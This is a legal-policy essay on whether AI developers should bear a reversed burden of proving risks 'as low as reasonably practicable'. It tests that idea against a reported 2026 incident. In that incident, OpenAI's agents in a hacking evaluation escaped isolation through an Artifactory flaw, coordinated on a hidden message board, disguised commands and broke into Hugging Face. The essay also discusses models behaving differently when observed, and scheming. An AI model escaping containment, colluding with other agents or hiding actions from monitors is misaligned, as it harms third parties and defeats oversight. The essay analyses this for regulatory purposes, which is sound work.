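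The regulator could ask for evidence about what the model does, how it works internally and how the developer trained it. For example, testers could train some models to follow instructions sincerely and others to follow them only when they appear to be observed. A developer would then have to identify the deceptive models by examining their internal workings in situations where all the models' outputs were identical. The regulator could also consider the company's safety culture, its emergency plans and how it protects its model weights.

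Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence did not yet exist. They knew of no research into the detailed workings of neural networks whose findings would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chance of AI causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe was 10 to 25%. His estimate was not about a single developer's model, but even the lower figure is 10,000 times the suggested limit for loss of control. A developer whose chief executive held that view would have to explain why the risk from its own model was so much lower.

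### Intolerable risks

In February 2025, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took the same approach in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that regulators define which risks are intolerable and that developers submit safety cases to show that their models stay within the limits. They did not trust companies to set the limits themselves, and cited a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts, depending on the question, wanted third parties to do it.

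Many of the thresholds Raman and colleagues suggest describe an ability instead of a probability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. This is easier to test than a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, though people can still disagree about what is substantial. A developer that crossed a threshold would sometimes only have to manage the risk more strictly, not stop. Raman and colleagues set their thresholds cautiously to leave a margin for error.

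They hold that no benefit could excuse an intolerable risk. For lesser risks, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits. British nuclear regulation has a similar structure, but it also requires operators to keep reducing tolerable risks until they are ALARP.

More recent bills in Congress give a larger role to auditors. *The Frontier Act*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, would use licensed outside organisations to assess whether the largest developers' safety policies achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would use similar auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks and take adequate precautions, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Requiring developers to undergo such an audit is milder than requiring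 them to prove a system safe before release, and may be easier to enact. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills had made little progress, while more modest ones had become law.

### Safe enough, or as safe as practicable?

A system can pass a threshold test and still fall short of the SFAIRP standard. Suppose that a regulator adopts the limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, and that the attack it fears would kill a million people. A developer shows that its model has a 1 in 200,000 chance of making the attack possible, so the model passes. But for £1 million the developer could have added a filter that halved the risk. The expected number of deaths avoided is:

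1,000,000 × (1/200,000 − 1/400,000) = 2.5

At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death, the filter is worth £5.66 million, more than five times its price. An employer would have to buy it under the SFAIRP duty, and even under an ordinary cost-benefit test.

A model can also fail the limit even though its developer satisfies SFAIRP. Suppose another developer has adopted every known safeguard, but its model still has a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the attack possible, which is five times the limit. The only precaution left is to withhold the model, which would cost the company £5 billion in revenue. The expected toll is 50 deaths. Preventing them is worth £113.2 million at HSE's figure, so the sacrifice is about 44 times the benefit. That is well beyond even a disproportion factor of 10, so the developer could probably prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable, and it could release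 the model if SFAIRP were the only rule.

Developers would also need different evidence for each test. To pass a threshold test, a developer has to show how much total risk remains. Under SFAIRP with a reverse burden, it has to justify leaving out each further safeguard, including some it may never have tried, by comparing the safeguard's cost with the reduction in risk.

This comparison can be easier when nobody knows the total risk. Suppose experts put the chance for the model without the filter anywhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2 million, so the developer cannot show that it meets the limit. A filter that halves the risk is worth between £566,000 and £56.6 million. Even at the bottom of that range, its £1 million price is less than twice the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 3 the developer has to buy it whichever expert is right. The disagreement would matter for a safeguard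 that had the same effect but cost £100 million, since the law would require it at the top of the range but not at the bottom.

A law based only on thresholds would give a developer no reason to buy the cheap filter once its model had met them. Some AI proposals adopt ALARP, which would still give the developer a reason to buy it.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

As soon as people began debating the idea in 2023, critics objected that nobody knew how to prove a capable model safe, so a rule that demanded proof would, if taken literally, ban AI development. Regulators might avoid this by demanding something less useful, such as thousands of pages of documents that only large companies could produce, or proof of something narrow, like a model never outputting a racial slur.

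Critics also objected to using the FDA as an example, because they thought it had often kept safe and effective medicines from patients. They suggested aviation regulators instead. Supporters replied that an AI regulator, like the FDA, would be criticized both for approving dangerous products and for delaying useful ones, whereas few people complain that planes are too safe. Another worry was that strict rules might hold back a careful developer while a reckless one went ahead. This is most plausible if the reckless developer is beyond the regulator's reach.

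One answer to the objection that a burden of proof would amount to a ban was to speak of a "burden of evidence" instead. A developer might report how much effort it had spent trying to make its model misbehave and that it had found no problems. Developers could meet such a rule, but it may give up most of what supporters wanted. It resembles an evidential burden, because if such a report were enough, the regulator would again have to show that the model was dangerous.

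Such a report would also fall far short of establishing a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. Even in the simplest case, where a failure occurs at random and testers can provoke it safely, they would need about 300,000 independent tests without a single failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 uses. The tests would have to resemble real use, and a model that recognised when it was being tested could pass them all and still be dangerous. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes do recognise this.

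Supporters also argued that regulators should be flexible about evidence. A developer might show that its training method prevents deception, without having to catch the model lying. Where no adequate evidence existed, supporters accepted the delay and thought companies should have to develop the tests. The 2024 bill came close to this position for "extremely high-concern" systems. When defining these systems and setting the terms for their release, the agency would consider factors such as whether a mathematical proof showed the system to be robustly aligned. thezvi doubted that any system in that class could qualify, and read the provision to mean that nobody could build or deploy one for now.

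Bengio and colleagues gave a better answer to the claim that the rule would ban all AI, pointing out that it is easier to demonstrate that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited. A developer can show that a weak model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe, without having to prove that it would never try. The rule would therefore leave many models on the market and ban only those too capable for this argument, until their developers found another that regulators accepted.

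## Which AI proposals use ALARP or "reasonably practicable" as the standard?

Several groups of researchers have suggested ALARP for AI since 2023, usually in a paragraph or two. They have applied it to systems including hiring tools, weld-inspection software, and frontier models.

### A "third way" for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, mainly covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect who gets a job, a place in education or a public service. Article 9 required the risks from these systems to be reduced "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a company can always add one more safeguard, so it would not know when to stop. Frontier models now come under other parts of the Act and a separate code of practice.

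The phrase came from European law on medical devices, where the Commission had already rejected ALARP. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for these devices, had treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, three years after it lost its case against the British SFAIRP test. The European version of the standard then required manufacturers to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported that they were then unsure when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

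Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI companies to behave similarly. A company would claim to have ignored cost but would stop at the "state of the art", which might mean whatever the large technology firms were doing. In January 2023, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI. If Google's practice defined the state of the art, its commercial worries could weaken the duty for all AI companies.

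The European Parliament proposed reducing risks "as far as technically feasible", with the remaining risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Mengozzi had used the words "technically feasible" for a duty that did not allow cost to be considered, but the Parliament's other amendments called for proportionate measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's approach and suggested ALARP as a "third way" if the Parliament and the Commission could not agree.

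They thought ALARP might improve on the Parliament's wording because it allows for cost without needing other clauses to soften it, and favours safety by excusing a company only when the cost is grossly disproportionate. They also cited HSE's view that a greater risk justifies a greater disproportion, which they thought suited a technology whose worst harms are unlikely but very severe.

Companies profit from resolving doubts in favour of lower costs, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that uncertainties "must be resolved in favour of precaution" and that regulators and affected people should help to decide which risks are acceptable. They did not propose putting the legal burden of proof on the company, though this would be one way to favour precaution, because a company with inconclusive evidence would lose. According to Koessler and colleagues, the negotiated version of Article 9 requires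 that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" and omits the Parliament's word "reasonably".

### Two limits with ALARP between them

Koessler and colleagues describe a way to combine ALARP with risk thresholds for frontier AI, based on the two-limit scheme that British nuclear regulators and many industries use. If the risk is above the upper limit, the activity may not go ahead. If it is below the lower limit, the company need not do anything more. Between the two limits, the company must reduce the risk until it is ALARP.

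Koessler and colleagues present using ALARP between the limits as an option and do not recommend it over others. A regulator could instead apply a different rule there, such as requiring the best available technology. ALARP may keep companies looking for improvements, but critics have called it vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would for now use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability, such as skill in biology, at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

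In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) mention the same scheme as a possible objective, or definition of "safe enough", for a safety case. The objective could also be a single risk threshold or a comparison, such as a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver. They expect early safety cases to rely on rougher objectives, such as capability thresholds, and later ones to measure risk more directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also co-wrote this paper, so it is not independent support for the scheme.

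### How the scheme would sort three models

Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is acceptable. Suppose that a regulator applied these limits to three frontier models:

| Model | Yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people | Result |
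|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2,000 | Unacceptable: the developer must reduce the risk or withhold the model |
| B | 1 in 50,000 | Between the limits: the developer must reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| C | 1 in 2 million | Acceptable: the developer need not do more |

SFAIRP alone might let the developer release model A if the cost of every remaining safeguard was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce. Under the two-limit scheme, the developer must reduce the risk anyway or keep the model off the market.

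For model B, the expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, a filter that halved the risk would be worth £22,640 a year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would not have to spend more than £226,400 a year on it, which is very little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. For rare disasters, ALARP may therefore require much less than people expect, unless the law treats one disaster that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 separate deaths. The Dutch nuclear industry's limits do this by making the acceptable probability 100 times lower for an accident that would kill ten times as many people.

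The developer of model C does not have to do anything more, even if it could halve the risk by changing a setting for free. The duties in the 1974 Act have no such lower limit, so they would still require the change.

These results depend heavily on the limits the regulator chooses. Koessler and colleagues also cite Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, under which a yearly probability of 1 in a billion is unacceptable for an accident of the same size. All three models would fail those limits, as well as the limit of 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration.

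The accuracy of the risk estimates matters just as much. If the figure for model B could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk might be as high as 1 in 5,000, which is unacceptable, or as low as 1 in 500,000, which is still between the limits. The developer could not release model B if it had to prove that the risk was below the upper limit, but it could if the regulator had to prove that the risk was above that limit. Koessler and colleagues do not say whether the developer or the regulator should bear the burden of proof.

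### When has a company done enough?

The most detailed attempt to apply ALARP to AI concerns engineering software. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, whose co-authors include HSE staff, studied a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compared three ways of checking the images:

- A human inspector checks every image, at £350 each. They assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake.
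- The network decides alone.
- The network checks every image, and the inspector reviews those in which it reports a serious defect.

They calculated each method's expected cost for each possible weld condition by multiplying the cost of each possible verdict by its probability and adding the results. The costs covered inspections, repairs and failures of welds with unrepaired defects. For a sound weld, the expected cost was £44 with the combined method and £350 with the inspector alone. For a cracked weld, it was £3,441 with the combined method and £1,350, including the repair, with the inspector alone, because the network sometimes passed a cracked weld as sound. If the defects were evenly divided among the three types studied, the combined method would be cheaper overall only if at least about 84.5% of the welds were sound.

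The calculation can favour the inspector even when the network has made no mistakes. The network correctly identified all 60 test images of "lack of penetration", a defect in which the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint. Its expected cost for these welds was still £4,502, compared with £3,350 for the inspector, because 60 images is a small sample and the statistical method allowed for about a 1-in-64 chance that the network would pass such a weld as sound.

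Di Francesco and colleagues then calculated the most a company should pay for further testing. Testing is valuable if the result could change which method the company should use. For a project with 100 images of this defect, even perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would save only £5,107. They treat the network's risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth.

That is an ordinary cost-benefit test. A disproportion factor of 3 would raise the limit to £15,321, so the British duty could require a £10,000 round of tests that the company could skip under their rule. The comparison is rough because their figure includes savings on repairs and inspections as well as on failures. Buhl and colleagues also leave out gross disproportion when they describe ALARP as requiring "all reasonable mitigations". A developer could therefore accept ALARP while having a weaker standard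 than HSE's in mind.

The method would be hard to use for a frontier model, because the developer can't list everything that people might do with the model and has no past catastrophes from which to estimate the cost of a mistake. Di Francesco and colleagues could list every possible output of their network, estimate the cost of each mistake and test the network on labelled images.

### Catastrophes and the timing of safeguards

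In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety and law at the University of York, recommend ALARP for frontier AI to deal with the worst catastrophes. Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem infinite even if a model had only a negligible chance of causing one. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer could still deploy the model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

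ALARP works only if the catastrophe is given a finite value. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to it, and the developer must take every precaution, including never deploying the model. At HSE's figure for preventing a death, the lives of the world's 8 billion people are worth about £18,000 trillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth about £18 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £181 million. Counting future generations would make that limit much higher.

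Feakins and colleagues also criticise earlier work on frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model passes its tests. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design process, of which testing is only one part. They therefore argue that a safety case should cover a system from the start of development until its withdrawal.

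Timing matters for ALARP because a safeguard's cost can depend on when a developer considers it. Suppose removing dangerous biological information from the training data would cost £2 million before training, but retraining the model without it would cost £200 million. A developer that first considered the problem just before release might be able to show that £200 million was grossly disproportionate, though it could not have shown this for £2 million at the start. A law that counted only the costs on the day of release would therefore reward the developer for waiting.

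Feakins and colleagues let the duty holder decide whether to accept the remaining risk or do more to reduce it. They mention work by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that cut a measure of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the risk that was left, but a tenfold reduction does not show that the risk is ALARP, because the next safeguard might cost little. In a British prosecution, the court would decide for itself whether the developer should have done more.

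### What developers use instead

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions ALARP as an established technique, described in the international risk assessment standard IEC 31010:2019, and contrasts it with frontier developers' methods.

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. A test of a model's abilities can show that a harm is possible, but the likelihood also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be. It would also make ALARP harder to apply, because a developer must know roughly how much a safeguard reduces the risk to compare its benefit with its cost.

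Many developers also measure "marginal risk", the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. They disagree on the baseline, which may be what people can do without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk could rise without anyone noticing. If each new model added 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, each increase would look small, but ten releases would add 1 in 10,000.

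ALARP would make it harder for a developer to justify its model's risk by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous model, because it would still have to consider what more it could do to make its own model safer. But total risk could keep rising under ALARP if no reasonably practicable safeguards remained, so a regulator would still need to set an upper limit.

Ziosi and colleagues leave open the choice of a better standard. They caution that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms are hard to quantify. ALARP shares some of this weakness because it also compares costs with benefits, although its gross disproportion requirement leaves a margin for error.

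### Who would have to prove it?

Buhl and colleagues come closest to combining ALARP with a burden on the developer. In the safety cases they describe, the reviewer assumes a system is unsafe until the developer's arguments are convincing. This resembles affirmative safety, but ALARP is only one of the objectives they mention, and persuading a reviewer is different from bearing a legal burden in court. They also suggest that regulators could later use a safety case to assess whether a developer had been negligent, though in an ordinary negligence claim the claimant would have to prove negligence.

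For comparison, the table also includes affirmative safety and the 2026 New South Wales law on AI in the workplace, which come from outside this group of papers.

| Proposal or law | What it covers | Use of the standard | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and Bello y Villarino | High-risk systems in the EU | Suggested as a compromise | No burden assigned |
| Koessler and colleagues | Frontier AI | Option, between two limits | No burden assigned |
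| Buhl and colleagues | Frontier AI | Option, as a safety case objective | Developer must convince a reviewer |
| Di Francesco and colleagues | Engineering models | Recommended, but with an ordinary cost-benefit test | Duty holder documents its reasons and an auditor evaluates them |
| Feakins and colleagues | Frontier AI | Recommended briefly | Duty holder documents its reasons and decides whether to accept the remaining risk |
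| Ziosi and colleagues | Frontier AI | Passing reference | No burden assigned where they discuss ALARP |
| Wasil and colleagues | High-risk frontier AI | Fixed thresholds instead | Developer must satisfy a regulator before proceeding |
| New South Wales law | Businesses that use AI at work | "Reasonably practicable" is the legal duty | Probably the prosecutor |

In discussing ALARP, none of the six papers combines it with a legal burden of proof on the developer. This may be because they draw mainly on engineering standards and regulators' guidance. In British law, the reverse burden comes from section 40, so a proposal that adopts only ALARP does not include it.

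## Do the reasons for reversing the burden at work apply to AI developers?

In R v Davies, the Court of Appeal gave five reasons why the 1974 Act could make the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A legislature that wanted to put the same burden on AI developers would have to justify it separately, because Davies and Chargot settled the point only for that Act. Courts sometimes reconsider reverse burdens even in old laws. In R v AH Ltd, the Court of Appeal heard that it had done so for one in corruption law in R v Webster (2010).

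An attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 can be used to test the five reasons, because both the company and outside investigators published detailed accounts of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. It ran the models as agents, which work through a task on their own using software tools, and disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet. There they found login credentials that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these to break into Hugging Face, a company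 that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

The 1974 Act protects health and safety, so it would probably not cover stolen code. Suppose instead that an AI law copied section 40 of the Act and required developers, so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP), to stop their systems from breaking into other people's computers.

### A chosen and regulated activity

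The first reason in Davies was that people who go into a regulated business, probably for gain, accept the controls that come with it. Frontier developers fit this description at least as well as the owner of a plant hire firm. They decide which models to train, and they know the work can be dangerous. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and expected many other models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

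One objection is that employers in 1974 were used to safety legislation, whereas today's AI developers started work before anyone had imposed such a duty on them. This is a good argument against punishing past conduct but a weak one against a law that covers only future models, because a company that trains another model after the law passes has chosen to do so.

Developers that can't tell whether they are in the regulated field are harder to deal with. An employer knows that it employs people, but if an AI law applied to models above a certain level of ability, a developer might learn that its model was covered only after training and testing it. The law might also miss important models. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*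 reports that Europe's reporting rules may not reach it.

The reason is also somewhat circular, because Parliament could regulate any activity and then claim that everyone who took part had accepted the burden of proof. A developer's choice of business is a good reason to give it a safety duty, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof.

### Exposure to risk

The second reason was that the accused has nothing to prove until the prosecution has proved that the accused exposed someone to a risk. The prosecution may find that fairly easy once an AI system has done harm. In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a nine-year-old boy leaned through a gap beside some electric gates and pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The gates opened and crushed him to death. The trial judge stopped part of the case against EGS, which had installed the electrical components, because he thought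 the prosecution could not show that the risk was foreseeable.

The Court of Appeal reversed him. The prosecution had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, and a risk can exist whether or not anyone is aware of it. The prosecution also did not have to prove that EGS had caused the death.

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One of the outside investigators was less reassured, and wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning "might be the last one we get". A court that followed EGS would not have to decide how unusual the attack was before the burden passed to OpenAI, so the company could not keep the burden on the prosecution by arguing that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate.

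A later case, R v Tangerine (2011), is slightly more favourable to defendants. According to Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine*, prosecutors argued that foreseeability mattered only to the defence of reasonable practicability. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions but treated foreseeability as relevant to whether there was a risk.

The prosecution has much more to do if nothing has gone wrong yet. Lord Hope said in Chargot that it must then identify the particular risk and prove how the accused broke its duty. A prosecutor doesn't have to persuade anyone that an unguarded blade can cut people, but one who accused a developer of exposing the public to an AI takeover would have to make jurors sure that the danger was real, while reputable experts told them it was science fiction. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with nuclear power but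 concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear beside those of a nuclear one.

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another says it is effectively zero. Jurors who find both credible must acquit, and section 40 does not apply. Jurors who accept a low figure still have no fixed line between a small risk and a fanciful one. In R v Porter (2008), the Court of Appeal set aside the conviction of a headmaster whose pupil had fallen from a playground step, because the school had not exposed the child to a real risk. According to the New Law Journal, the court held that no objective test would fit every case.

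The reverse burden would therefore help least with the disasters that worry its supporters most. Prosecutors could partly get round this by charging a smaller risk that is easier to prove. After July 2026, it would be hard to call it fanciful that a badly contained agent might break into another company's computers, and the precautions against that would also help to contain a more dangerous system. But this works only if a catastrophe has smaller precursors. If a model behaved well until it could seize control, prosecutors would have nothing to charge beforehand.

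### What outsiders could see

The third reason for reversing the burden was that the facts are within the accused's knowledge. The investigation of the attack shows how heavily outsiders can depend on a developer. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

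Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI supplied all of it:

- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It provided a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps.
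- They could not run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had locked it away, and said its own researchers could not use it either.
- They saw no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts, but they relied on OpenAI's assurance about this.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

The agreed scope also left out much of what a court would want to know. The investigators did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to look for root causes in training and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

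OpenAI addressed some of these questions in its own report. But a critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning and gave none of the employees' reasoning. On 27 June, for instance, OpenAI's staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and only OpenAI can explain why.

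A prosecutor would not need a company's invitation to investigate. The defence in R v AH Ltd cited HSE's investigative powers as one argument against the reverse burden. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* suggested that legislation should compel AI companies to submit to investigations after serious incidents. Such powers would stop a company from choosing which records to hand over.

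They would not make the records easy to understand. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

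### What the developer did not know

OpenAI had better access than anyone else, but it still missed what its agents were doing. In late May an internal team noticed agents getting onto the internet when they should not have. After the June alert, agents caused an outage in early July, and staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Its models had also broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not find evidence that they might have done so until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

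OpenAI knew even less about why its models behaved this way. When it reviewed its training records after the attack, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use. The agents did this more often as one training run went on. The records also had flaws. Wijk and colleagues estimated that an agent had disguised a command in over 7% of the transcripts, although every case they found was a small and obvious experiment.

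People also drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues thought the main aim was to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

However, section 40 would require a developer to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, not to explain its model's motives. OpenAI is well informed about the precautions it could have taken. It reported that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It had used similar monitoring before, mainly on internal coding agents and less on research tests. That does not prove it should have extended the monitoring sooner, which might have cost too much or raised too many false alarms. But OpenAI can find the cost and the false-alarm rate from its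 own records, while a prosecutor would have to get them from OpenAI.

The court in Davies considered facts to which the accused "readily has access" as well as those it already knows. A developer has such access to its training records even if it has never reviewed them. The third reason therefore applies well to the precautions a developer took or could have taken, but poorly to questions nobody can yet answer, such as whether a different training method would have produced a trustworthy model. The defence in R v AH Ltd accepted that a defendant who pleads ignorance can fairly be required to prove it, as in R v Johnstone, but argued that reasonable practicability is an objective matter and does not depend on what the defendant knew.

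### What the trial would examine

The fourth reason was that the trial should focus on what the accused did or should have done, not on what the regulator says it should have done. If an AI regulator had to prove that a particular safeguard was practicable, the developer's engineers could reply that it would have ruined the test or crippled the research, and the regulator might struggle to find anyone qualified to contradict them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies, which may limit how far courts can rely on expert testimony.

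The July attack suggests that this problem is smaller for some precautions than for others. Before the attack, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login credential for Artifactory, and agents in separate tests could leave messages for one another through it. OpenAI concluded afterwards that long-established principles, such as restricting each user's access and separating systems, were as vital as ever. An ordinary security expert could testify about these principles, so a prosecutor might well be able to prove what the developer should have done, as Australian prosecutors must.

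Training is different. Suppose OpenAI were charged with making the research model too persistent. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for solving complex problems, and only its own experiments could show how much usefulness the model would lose if it were less persistent. If OpenAI bore only an evidential burden on that issue, the prosecution might be unable to prove its case.

### The punishment

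The fifth reason, that the accused did not face prison, no longer applies to employers. A legislature could make it apply to AI developers by limiting the penalty to a fine on the company. That way, managers would not go to prison when a jury was unsure whether the company could practicably have done more. But a fine may matter little to a company of OpenAI's size.

If legislators added prison sentences, the reverse burden would be harder to defend. The 2024 bill that proposed 10 to 25 years for some offences left the burden with the prosecution. Supporters of a reverse burden could reply that AI poses a far greater threat than the reversing JCB in Davies, where the threat to society was one of the three questions the court asked. But serious harm cannot justify reversing the burden by itself, since prosecutors must still prove murder beyond reasonable doubt.

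### Proving a negative

A developer would also complain about having to prove a negative. To show that it could not reasonably have done more, it would seem to need an answer for every safeguard that anyone might suggest. The list of possible AI safeguards is open-ended and researchers keep adding to it, whereas a factory machine has a limited number of possible guards.

The length of the list can decide the case. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that any one safeguard was not reasonably practicable, and that the safeguards are independent of one another. If the prosecution suggests three, the probability that none of them was practicable is:

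0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

That is just above 50%, so the developer succeeds on the balance of probabilities. Adding a fourth safeguard lowers the figure to about 41% and the developer loses, even though its evidence on each safeguard is equally strong. Juries don't multiply probabilities like this, but the calculation shows why a defendant would want the prosecution to settle on a short list of safeguards.

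British courts reduce the difficulty but do not remove it. Even after Chargot, prosecutors must give fair notice of their case, so a developer could focus its defence on the precautions the prosecutors name. The court in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* called the defence "flexible" because the law does not restrict how the accused may prove it. A developer could use its own test results, evidence of what other companies do, or expert evidence that a further safeguard would have achieved little.

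Following common practice does not always show that a defendant did enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case over a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. In the EGS case, an industry witness testified that installers commonly put the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The Court of Appeal saw no reason to think this practice extended to gates with a gap that a child could lean through. Similarly, a developer that isolated its agents the way its competitors did might not be able to rely much on that practice if its own model was much more persistent than theirs.

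Some negatives are easy to prove. OpenAI could show that it could not have repaired an undiscovered flaw in Artifactory. It would then have to explain why its agents could reach the internet by exploiting a flaw in just one service.

### Keeping evidence, or avoiding it

A developer that has to prove its case needs records, so the burden should encourage it to write down each safeguard it rejected, what the safeguard would have cost and what it would have achieved. Ordinary negligence law, under which the injured person has to prove fault, can have the opposite effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting risks in case the record later helps someone to sue them. They suggest that a legislature could require developers to investigate risks, treat such investigation as evidence of care, or make developers pay for certain harms even if they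 were careful.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation. They cite research involving judges, attorneys and insurers that found that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability.

But the prosecution still has to prove that there was a risk, and where experts dispute the danger, its best evidence may be the developer's own test results. A developer might then be safest keeping excellent records of its precautions and not looking too hard for dangers. Under EGS, failing to notice a risk is no answer at this first stage, but that makes little difference if nobody outside the company can run the tests. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar problem in Japanese nuclear power, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let safety problems persist until the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

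Companies might also share less with the public. OpenAI published the warnings it had missed and admitted that some could have led to an earlier response. A company that expected to be on trial might not have published them. OpenAI's outside lawyers had already brought in experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and companies can often keep work done for their lawyers confidential. Wijk and colleagues knew that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and acknowledged that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. A reverse burden would probably need a separate duty to test for dangers and report them, so that a developer could not benefit from ignorance.

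### Convicting amid scientific doubt

In Davies, any reasonable doubt was about whether a man had taken enough care around a reversing digger, which jurors could judge for themselves. With AI, the doubt could be about an unsolved scientific problem. Suppose a prosecutor argues that a developer should have penalised its model during training for probing its surroundings. Half the experts think this would have stopped the behaviour, and the other half think it would only have taught the model to hide it. If the jurors cannot decide between them, they must convict, because the developer has the burden of proof on a question that scientists have not settled.

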